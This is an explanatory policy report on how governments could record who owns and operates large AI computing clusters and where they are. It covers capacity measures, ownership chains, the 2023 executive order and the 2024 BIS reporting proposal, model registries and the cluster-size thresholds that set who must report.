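# Reporting who owns large AI computing clusters and where they are: disclosure, customer checks and verification

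## What a large AI cluster is and why governments want a record of its owner

An AI cluster is a set of specialized chips networked closely enough to work on one task, usually in one data center. The largest contain hundreds of thousands of chips and cost billions of dollars. Since 2023, agencies and legislators in the United States have drafted rules and bills on reporting these clusters. Some would require the companies behind them to tell the government who they are, how much computing capacity they run and where it is. Others would require companies that rent out computing to identify their customers. Some other countries already require data center operators to disclose their energy use, and researchers have proposed an international register of AI chips.

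### Chips, networks and clusters

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Training and running a neural network consists mostly of such operations. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's H100 and its Blackwell successors, but Google and Amazon also design their own, called the TPU and Trainium. An H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from the research group Epoch AI. A current chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven.

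No single chip could train a leading model in a useful time, so developers split the work across many chips. Each chip handles a share of the data or a slice of the model, and the chips repeatedly exchange intermediate results during training. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so a cluster needs fast networking. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of computing that "can be viewed as a single system", even if its parts are far apart, and adds that the cost of communication usually keeps it in one large data center. Under this definition, two buildings ten miles apart with fast fiber between them could count as one cluster or two, so a reporting rule has to specify how to count them.

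### Measuring capacity

A cluster's size is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second. An H100 chip performs at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database uses the H100's peak as a unit and converts other chips into "H100-equivalents". Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

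The size of a training run is the total number of operations it performs, in FLOP, whereas FLOP/s is a rate. The total depends on how long the cluster runs and how much of its peak rate it sustains. If the cluster of 100,000 H100s sustained 40 percent of its peak for 90 days, it would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations.

United States export rules use a different measure for single chips, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It does about half as many on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The multiplication is meant to keep a chip's score from depending on which number format its maker quotes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that speed usually falls in proportion as bit length rises, so the choice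 between TPP and H100-equivalents seldom changes how chips compare.

Owners could misreport either measure by mistake. Nvidia's data sheets normally give speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the stated speed (to 3.958 × 10¹⁵ for the H100), though most work does not benefit from it. An owner who copied that figure would report twice the real capacity. A GB200 is a package containing two B200 chips, and Epoch AI finds that when industry sources speak of 50,000 GB200 chips, they usually mean 50,000 B200s. If owners have to report only the "number of chips", the count could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

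Memory and the links between chips also affect what a cluster can do, especially when it is running a finished model for users, so peak arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### How much there is, and who owns it

Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of these were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go into operation after it is sold. The capacity sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of everything sold through 2025. If owners updated a register only once a year, it would be missing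 a large part of the stock by the next update.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 percent of total AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Governments and universities used to own many of the large AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) documents how companies displaced them as the machines turned from scientific tools into industrial ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

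A government could cover about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by having five companies each file a form, but the public already knows the most about those five. The remaining 29 percent, which includes capacity owned by smaller rental companies and Chinese buyers, is harder to cover. Epoch AI's ownership figures also exclude smuggled chips.

All of these numbers are estimates that researchers piece together from earnings statements, analysts' reports and press coverage, because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. Epoch AI puts the uncertainty on most of its chip sales figures at a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Its separate database of individual sites covers perhaps 46 percent of the world's running capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, so the location of roughly half of the world's AI computing is not public.

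### Owner, operator, landlord, customer

The question of who owns a cluster often has no single answer. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the data center, Oracle supplies the computing and OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that a joint venture or a special-purpose company may hold part of a site, as will be the case at Meta's Hyperion data center, and that a technology company may have pledged its cluster as collateral for a loan. Microsoft acquires some computing from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, which puts two companies between the chips and the person using them.

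The parties at Abilene are all American. The chain can as easily cross borders, as in this invented case of a cluster in Malaysia:

| Role | Company's home | What the company knows first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord (owns the land and building) | Malaysia | The tenant's name, the size of the grid connection |
| Operator (runs the facility) | Singapore | Power drawn, number of racks, who has physical access |
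| Owner (holds title to the chips) | United States | Chip models and quantities, the rental contract |
| Customer (rents the computing) | Indonesia, with an ultimate parent in China | What the chips are computing |

Malaysia can inspect the building, and the United States can question the owner and attach conditions to the export of the chips. Neither can easily question the customer, who is the only one able to say for certain what the cluster is for. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue more generally in *AI supply chain country report* that a government's options in the AI industry depend partly on whether a company is headquartered in the country or only operates there under foreign ownership, and that neither tie alone amounts to control.

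Export officials have dealt with this by tracing ownership up to the ultimate parent company. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), part of the United States Commerce Department, confirms that sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a United States arms embargo, including China. In the invented case, a seller would need a license to supply the chips to the Indonesian company. Renting the chips is a separate issue, which a record of owners does not cover.

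The gap between the computing power a company uses and what it owns is widest at the companies that most interest regulators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably more than any other developer, and that Anthropic had the use of about 1.2 million. Both companies owned very little of that hardware. A register of owners alone would have listed Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave but not their customers OpenAI and Anthropic. This is the main reason proposals for reporting by owners tend to come with proposals for know-your-customer checks by cloud providers.

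### Why count computing at all

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the most practical part of AI development for regulators to track, compared with data, algorithms, trained models and people. It is detectable, because a big training run takes thousands of chips in a large building with a heavy power supply. It is excludable, because people can be denied physical access to chips, whereas anyone with a copy of a model file can make another. It is also quantifiable, and few firms make the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the specialized memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines.

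Some of the four reasons have held up better than others. Concentration has held up best, although Huawei now has a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6 percent of chips in 2025. Detectability is good for the biggest sites but poorer for smaller ones, since a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Excludability is the weakest, because a government can block shipments of chips to another country, but customers there can still rent chips elsewhere and use them over a network.

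Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable, and they list ways tracking could fail or do harm. Better algorithms and chips let developers do more with less hardware, so clusters too small to report today may matter later. Some dangerous systems, such as a narrow model for military use, may never need a large cluster. Collecting the information also creates a store of commercial and strategic secrets that could leak. The first safeguard they propose is to exclude small-scale computing and non-AI computing from any scheme.

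The main limit of a hardware record is that it doesn't show what a cluster is doing, only that it exists and how fast it is. The same chips can train a new model, answer users' questions or choose advertisements. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving users. Google spreads its chips over its AI laboratory, its search and advertising systems and the outside companies that rent from it. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five largest American developers add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of 16 million running in the world, so most large clusters on a register would be doing something other than frontier AI development.

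Cloud providers can narrow this gap somewhat. They mostly rent to developers who want to avoid the upfront cost of a data center, and they keep billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, conclude that these records are probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model, and to measure how much computing a job has used. To establish what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, a provider would also need the customer's code and data, or new techniques that let the customer prove such facts without sharing either.

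### Three reasons for wanting the record

The proposals differ so much partly because their supporters want to know different things.

Residents and local officials care about power, water and land. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* collects surveys that show strong opposition in the United States. In March 2026 Gallup found 71 percent of adults against building AI data centers in their area, and by the summer 54 percent told Pew that data centers are mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January. Data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, and a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report projects 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. Whether the chips inside are AI chips makes little difference to these concerns. Residents need to know how much power and water the site uses and which company is responsible for it.

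Export enforcement requires nearly the opposite information. Officers want to know where particular chips are and who ultimately controls the company holding them, and a few thousand chips in a rented hall can matter as much as a giant campus. The United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved many there. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of all the computing in China, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. Trade statistics for those two years suggest smuggling too, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Remote use is also part of the problem, and a rule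 in the Federal Register (2026) makes licenses for chip exports to China conditional on the final recipient screening its customers.

Smugglers will not report their chips, so reporting helps detect smuggling mostly by identifying the chips that honest owners hold. If those owners declare theirs, officials can look for chips that a maker sold but that are not in any declared cluster.

The third purpose is early warning about dangerous AI development. A developer needs the hardware before it can train a frontier model, so governments could use a list of the largest clusters and their users to see where the next such model could come from before it exists. Governments now depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time (0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025),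 and Heim and colleagues warn that such self-reporting may become less reliable as companies gain more reason to obscure the results. An early-warning record can omit small sites and need not follow individual chips, but it must name the customer. It must also be recent, since a cluster recorded a year late may already have finished the training run.

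## Reports from cluster owners to governments

The most developed scheme for reports by cluster owners is American, although the government only ran it as a trial. It began on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. In section 4.2(a)(ii), he gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company, individual or organization that acquires, develops or possesses a "potential large-scale computing cluster" (Federal Register, 2023). Each report had to cover the existence and location of the cluster and the total computing power available in it.

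The order also set an interim size threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second at peak, about half the peak of the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President collect information from industries that matter for national defense.

A neighboring provision, section 4.2(a)(i), applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A company that owned a large cluster and developed such a model had to report on both.

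### The pilot survey

BIS began by issuing a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo discussed the survey that day at Stanford University. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* reports that she said companies would have to inform her department every time they trained a new large language model, and share their safety results. Three days later, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that companies now also had to report any cluster large enough to train the most powerful systems.

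BIS chose which companies to survey based on their models, which was reasonable for a pilot but left a gap. The order also covered specialist rental companies that had large enough clusters but no models of their own, and these did not fit BIS's description of the companies it surveyed. The gap was probably small in early 2024, because most of the biggest owners of AI chips were also developing large models. BIS has to keep the answers confidential and has not published them.

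### The 2024 reporting proposal

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making the survey a permanent requirement. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the plan as applying to leading AI developers and cloud providers. But the proposed regulation (Federal Register, 2024) would also have applied to a company that kept all of its chips for its own use.

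The duty fell on "covered U.S. persons", which meant American citizens and permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and any organization formed under American law, including its foreign branches. Universities and research centers counted too.

The duty to report therefore depended on where the owner was legally based, wherever the cluster was. A company incorporated in Delaware would have had to report a cluster it held in Malaysia. On a literal reading, a company incorporated in Singapore would not have had to report a cluster in Texas unless it held the cluster through an American subsidiary. The order itself did not limit reporting to owners legally based in the United States. It is less clear whether foreign subsidiaries of American companies would have had to report, because a subsidiary is a separate company, not a branch, and BIS did not address them.

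A training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would have triggered a report, as would "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster above the size threshold. Anyone who did either, or planned to within six months, would have had to notify BIS by email on the next quarterly date (the 15th of January, April, July or October).

Suppose the rule had been in force and a company planned to take over a large cluster on September 1. The process would have gone roughly like this:

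- On April 15 the company notifies BIS of the plan, because September 1 falls before October 15, the end of the six-month window.
- BIS replies with detailed questions. If it sends them on May 1, the company has 30 calendar days and must answer by May 31.
- If BIS finds the answers incomplete, the company has 14 days to send a revised version, and another 14 each time a revision still falls short.
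- If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days, though it can ask for an extension.
- On July 15 the company lists the cluster again, since the purchase is still ahead.
- On October 15 it reports the purchase as done. If it has no further plans, it confirms this every quarter for the next seven quarters, and then it can stop.

All of these deadlines applied to companies. BIS set itself no deadline for sending the questions, so the time between a notice and a usable record would have depended on how quickly its staff worked. In the example, BIS could have had full details about three months before the chips changed hands. But a company that decided on a purchase on April 16 and completed it in May would not have had to tell BIS until July 15.

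The wording of the trigger is a bigger problem than the timetable. Biden's order covered anyone who "possesses" a large cluster, whereas the proposed regulation covered anyone "coming into possession" of one. Read literally, the regulation required no report from a company that already had a cluster when the rule took effect and planned no other. BIS evidently meant to include such companies, because it wrote in the accompanying explanation that those which had already developed large clusters would have to file. Selling or dismantling a cluster did not trigger a report either. BIS expected companies to report changes to their earlier filings, but the regulation's text was much clearer about adding clusters to the record than about removing them.

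The proposal also left unclear which company at a site had to file. It defined twelve terms, among them "company", "model weights" and "United States", but not "acquiring", "developing" or "possession". At Abilene, Oracle might have reported the cluster because it supplies the computing, and Crusoe might have done so because it developed the data center. If both had filed, BIS would have had to work out that the two reports described the same machines, and the proposal included no identifier to link them. It is also possible that neither would have filed, each assuming that the other had.

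BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the number to grow over the next few years, though the Secretary could limit this by updating the thresholds. The lower bound of zero is odd, because BIS had surveyed the industry earlier that year. Perhaps it wanted to avoid revealing anything about the survey's results.

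### What owners and developers would have reported

The reporting requirements in the order and the proposed regulation differed slightly. The table compares the fields that the order prescribed with the topics that the regulation would have required BIS to ask about.

| Subject | Information | Prescribed in the order | Required topic in the proposed regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Existence | Yes | No |
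| Cluster | Location | Yes | No |
| Cluster | Total computing power | Yes | No |
| Model | Current and planned training, and how the company protects it from intruders | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Who owns and who holds the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protect them | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do harm, and what the company did in response | Yes | Yes |
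| Either | Other information on the safety and reliability of models, or on activities or risks that raise national security concerns | No | Yes |

The three facts about clusters that section 4.2(a)(ii) was written to obtain are missing from the regulation's list of topics. They appear only in the notice's introduction, where BIS summarized the order. BIS could still have asked for them, because the list was a minimum and it could add questions in the instructions it sent to each company. I would not read much intent into the omission, since the drafters may have taken the order's requirements for granted.

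The omission would have mattered, though, if BIS had finalized the rule in 2024. Once the order was revoked, owners would still have had to report a new cluster, but BIS would no longer have been required to ask where it was.

BIS's reasons for the rule help explain why it focused mostly on models. The agency argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would have to build these models into equipment such as aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software. It said the government therefore needed to know how safe and reliable the models were, how well companies protected them, and what an adversary could do with them. BIS wanted information about hardware mainly to count the companies with enough computing to develop such a model, in case the government had to stimulate more development. It did not mention chip smuggling or the power and water that clusters use.

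Neither document required the other details an export officer would want, such as the model and number of the chips, the owner's ultimate parent, the operator of the building or the names of customers. The order also gave no unit for total computing power, so an owner of H100s could have reported either the 8-bit speed or the 16-bit speed, which is half as high.

### After the order's revocation

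President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under the old order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind, as appropriate, any action that hindered the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

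The 2024 reporting proposal had not taken effect by July 20, 2026. BIS had proposed adding it to the Commerce Department's regulations as section 702.7, but on that date Part 702 still ended at section 702.6, according to the eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated online edition of those regulations.

It is less clear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposal. The *Regulatory Reform Report*, a government list of regulatory and deregulatory actions completed in fiscal year 2025, has an entry for BIS's firearms licenses but none for AI reports. This is weak evidence that BIS did not withdraw the proposal, since such a list might omit the withdrawal of a rule that was never in force. The answer makes little practical difference, because BIS would have to rework the proposal before using it. The proposal cites the revoked order as part of its authority and takes its cluster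 fields from that order.

BIS's interim final rule of November 2026 concerns data centers that rent computing to companies from arms-embargoed countries. It does not replace the 2024 proposal, which would have applied to American owners of large clusters whoever their customers were.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still runs mandatory surveys of industry. In an August 2025 notice, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, it sought to renew its general clearance for these surveys, with an expected 28,000 respondents. BIS had planned to use the same clearance for the AI reports. The notice does not mention AI, but it relies on the Defense Production Act and two older executive orders, not on the one that Trump revoked. BIS could therefore probably send cluster owners another questionnaire without writing a new rule.

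A questionnaire is a poor substitute for a standing duty to report, because BIS has to know that a company exists before it can send it one. BIS knows about Microsoft and Amazon, but it may not know about a new rental company or a special-purpose company set up to hold a single cluster. The answers also go out of date quickly because the market is growing so fast.

### Registers of models

More recent American policy has focused on models. In June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) contrasts this voluntary arrangement with the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026.

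Under Warner's bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, would set up a registry of frontier models within 90 days of enactment. Providers would have to register each model before putting it on the market. The bill defines a frontier model as one that shows, or could be modified to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and it sets no computing threshold. NIST would write procedures for registering a model, contesting the need to register it and removing it from the registry. A provider could also attest that it had submitted the model to a government test-bed. The bill does not require any information about the chips that trained the model, their owner or their location.

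King & Spalding describe the registry as public, but the bill's phrase, "a registry of frontier models that are available to the public", could describe only the models as public. The bill sets no separate fine for failing to register. Its fine of at least $100,000 a day is for providers that fail to give the National Security Agency access to a model 21 days before release.

A second Warner bill covers data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more. According to King & Spalding, it would require them to disclose their water and electricity use, among other things, but not their computing capacity. The firm thought both bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

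A register of models has a clear advantage over a register of clusters because it names the developer even when the developer owns no hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic would appear in Warner's registry. A register of models also covers a model trained on several clusters, each too small to report.

The registry's weakness is that a provider would register a model only after training it, shortly before selling it. A model used only inside the developer's company might never enter the registry, because the duty depends on introducing the model "into interstate or foreign commerce". Under the 2024 proposal for cluster reports, BIS could have learned of a cluster up to six months before the owner had it, and so before any training on it had begun. Cluster reports are therefore much better for early warning, though most of the reported clusters would never produce a frontier model.

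### What an owner's report leaves out

Biden's order sought reports on clusters from their owners, on models from their developers, and on some foreign customers from cloud providers. Section 4.2(c) directed the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a very large model. Section 4.2(d) added identity checks by foreign resellers of American cloud services.

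None of the prescribed fields linked these reports to each other. If Microsoft had reported a new cluster and OpenAI had reported a planned training run, BIS would have had to ask whether the run would use that cluster. Some large users would not have appeared in any report. For example, nobody would have had to name an American company that rented an entire cluster to run finished models for its own customers.

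The gap is wider for clusters abroad. The hypothetical cluster in Malaysia from the previous section has an American owner, a Singaporean operator and an Indonesian customer whose ultimate parent is in China. The owner would have reported the cluster's existence, location and speed. The operator and the Malaysian landlord would have had no duty to report. The US government would have learned of the customer only if Commerce had put the cloud provisions into force and the customer had started an enormous training run. If a Singaporean company had owned the chips, the United States would have received no report on the cluster.

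An owner's report may also be false, and the proposed regulation had a procedure for incomplete answers but none for checking whether complete answers were true. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment on the proposal by the think tank IAPS, recommended a voluntary channel for individual employees and third parties to report to BIS. An employee could then have told BIS about a cluster that the company had left out. Such a channel would work best at companies with many American staff, and less well for a cluster abroad maintained by a few contractors.

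## Size thresholds that decide which clusters are reported

Every reporting scheme needs a cluster size below which owners don't have to report. American agencies and treaty drafters have picked thresholds from 16 H100s to about 100,000. The thresholds differ mostly because the people who set them want to catch different things, but loose drafting also causes confusion. The 10²⁰ operations per second in Biden's executive order could mean 25,000 H100s or 200,000, depending on how an owner counts.

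### What goes into a threshold

Executive Order 14110 counted a cluster as large if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and had a combined theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The connection could be "transitive", meaning that if server A is linked to B and B is linked to C, then A and C count as connected. Without that word, hardly any cluster would qualify, because no server has a cable to all the others.

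The network test distinguishes a machine built for training from a hall full of unrelated servers. The co-location test determines where one cluster ends and the next begins. The order had no aggregation rule, which would count separate clusters together if they had the same owner or worked on the same task.

BIS's 2024 reporting proposal, as published in the Federal Register, raised the order's network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the words about a single data center. Two buildings joined by fast fiber would therefore have counted as two clusters under the order but might have counted as one under the proposal. This is uncertain because the proposal still referred to "data center networking", which could mean only the network inside a building. BIS also didn't specify whether the 300 Gbit/s applied to each cable, each server or each chip. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s ports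 would meet the threshold only if the owner added up their speeds.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, is more careful on this point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adds up all bandwidth between separate servers and sets the limit at 25 Gbit/s, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers. Chips also need to meet only one of three tests to count as one cluster: being in the same place, having links that exceed 25 Gbit/s, or being networked to work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building therefore count as a cluster even if no cable connects them.

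### The levels in H100-equivalents

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers without sparsity. Multiplying 989 by the 16-bit length gives a TPP of 15,824. The 8-bit speed gives 15,832 because of rounding. A threshold can be converted to H100-equivalents by dividing its operations per second by 9.89 × 10¹⁴ or its TPP by 15,824.

| Rule or draft | Level | Arithmetic | H100-equivalents |
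|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | 10²⁰ operations per second, 100 Gbit/s, one data center | 10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) | 101,000 |
| 2024 reporting proposal | 10²⁰ operations per second, 300 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) | 101,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025: seller sends BIS the buyer's certification | 253,000,000 TPP, cumulative | 253,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | 16,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: buyer notifies BIS | 26,900,000 TPP in a calendar year | 26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 | 1,700 |
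| 2026 remote access rule | 12,000,000 TPP at one site or across linked sites | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | 760 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: seller notifies BIS | 3,200,000 TPP | 3,200,000 ÷ 15,824 | 200 |
| MIRI draft treaty | 253,184 TPP, or 1,280 GB of chip memory | 253,184 ÷ 15,824 | 16 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, an export-control rule, in January 2025, never enforced it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Under the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the two smaller levels belonged to an exemption for buyers of modest quantities. The largest applied to sales in the United States and 18 partner countries and territories, where buyers had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside those places, or rent those companies enough computing to train the most advanced models.

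These levels measured chips sold to one buyer, wherever the buyer put them, so they are not strictly cluster sizes. They look arbitrary in TPP but are nearly round numbers of H100s, so BIS probably chose the number of chips first. The same is true of the rule's caps. The rule would have allowed an approved data center company up to 5,064,000,000 TPP in each country by 2027, or 320,000 H100-equivalents. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also gives 320,000 advanced chips.

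The threshold in the 2026 remote access rule applies only to computing supplied to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A data center with 100,000 H100s and no such customers is outside the rule. The threshold is low for a data center that does have them, and supplying them with five racks of Nvidia B200s exceeds it. Each rack holds 72 chips, and a B200 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so five racks equal about 900 H100s.

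Scher and colleagues explain most explicitly how they chose their threshold of 16 H100s. They want to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Very few individuals own that many H100s, which cost around $500,000 in total in 2025. The draft allows the limit to be lowered later, perhaps to eight, although Scher and colleagues expect even 16 to be hard to enforce.

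On the same assumptions, a cluster of 101,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the order required a developer to report a model, in 12 days. A developer could do the same run in about four months on a cluster a tenth as large, which would be far too small to report.

### Precision, sparsity and memory

Neither the order nor the 2024 proposal specified the bit length of an operation. That alone changes the number of H100s by a factor of two, and counting sparsity halves it again:

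- At 16 bits without sparsity, 10²⁰ operations per second takes 101,000 H100s.
- At 8 bits without sparsity, it takes 50,500.
- At 8 bits with sparsity, the figure most prominent on Nvidia's data sheets, it takes 25,300.

Two owners with identical clusters of 60,000 H100s could honestly reach opposite conclusions about whether they had to report. Blackwell chips make this worse because they also handle 4-bit numbers, at about double the 8-bit speed. An owner who counts 4-bit operations therefore reaches the threshold with about a quarter as many chips as one who counts 16-bit operations.

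BIS fixed two of the ambiguities in 2024. It specified speeds "without sparsity", and it added a note that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. An owner who counted that step as one operation would have needed 202,000 H100s to reach the threshold at 16 bits.

The proposal also referred to operations "for AI training", which might imply the bit length developers normally train with. But developers have been moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training, so on that reading the threshold would have fallen from 101,000 H100s toward 50,500 without any amendment. BIS could have avoided most of the problem by setting the threshold at 1.6 billion TPP, which is 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits.

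TPP doesn't measure memory, so the MIRI draft also has a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80. Ten H200s would exceed the memory limit while staying well under the TPP limit.

### How many clusters each level would catch

No public list of the world's clusters is complete enough to show how many exceed a given size threshold. The only official estimate, made by BIS in September 2024, is that zero to 15 companies would meet its reporting thresholds, which cover models as well as clusters.

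Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. That is enough for at most 158 clusters of 101,000 H100-equivalents or more, and the actual number must be lower.

A better guess needs an assumption about sizes. Suppose that clusters range from 10 to a million H100-equivalents and that each tenfold band (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on) holds the same total capacity, 3.2 million. The number of clusters above each level then follows:

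| Level in H100-equivalents | Ceiling | Estimate with equal capacity in each band |
|---|---|---|
| 101,000 (10²⁰ at 16 bits) | 158 | 12 |
| 50,500 (10²⁰ at 8 bits) | 317 | 26 |
| 16,000 | 1,000 | 85 |
| 760 | 21,000 | 1,800 |
| 16 | 1,000,000 | 87,000 |

The assumption probably puts too little capacity in the largest clusters. If 45 percent of the world's capacity were in sites averaging 200,000 H100-equivalents, there would be 36 such sites. At the end of 2025, there were probably between 10 and 40 clusters above the order's threshold, belonging to perhaps a dozen companies. The estimates in the lower rows are much less certain, and the one for 760 could easily be off by a factor of three. That estimate also includes all clusters of that size, whereas the remote access rule applies only to those with the customers it names.

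Still, the differences between rows are so large that the errors don't change the conclusion. At the order's threshold, a government office with a small staff could read every report. At a threshold of 760, it would be dealing with universities, banks and hundreds of small rental companies. At 16, it would be dealing with tens of thousands of owners, many of whom have never dealt with an export-control agency.

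### Fixed numbers age

A cluster at the order's level would have needed about 100,000 H100s, which would have cost $3.4 billion at the chip's release price of about $34,000. That was an extraordinary sum for one machine in 2023, but it no longer is. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI planned to add 660,000 AI chips in 2026 and to have nearly 1.44 million in operation (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, this one owner would have 14 times the computing power set by the order's level.

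BIS expected the order's threshold to become outdated quickly. Under the Diffusion Rule, the cap for an approved company rose every quarter, from 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 120,000 a year later and 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these caps about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need, which implies that it expected leading developers to need about 120,000 in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026. The cap for the last quarter of 2025 was 100,000, almost exactly the order's threshold, so BIS expected a cluster of that size to be about a year out of date by then.

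The usual solution is to revise the thresholds periodically. Biden's order required the Commerce Secretary to keep them up to date, and the Diffusion Rule combined its published schedule with a yearly review for the period after 2027. The MIRI draft allows faster changes. The head of its technical body could change the cluster-size threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

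Revising a threshold works only if the people doing it know whether to raise or lower it, and there are good arguments for both. As chips get faster and cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more ordinary clusters, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms let developers build the same model with less computing, which is a reason to lower it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal to block the development of superintelligence, would let an international agency lower its limits on computation for this reason.

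Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A government that wants to know who is at the frontier can keep raising it as the largest clusters grow. A government worried about a specific dangerous capability has to lower it, and accept that reports will increase both because the threshold is lower and because more clusters are large enough to exceed it.

### Splitting clusters and spreading out training

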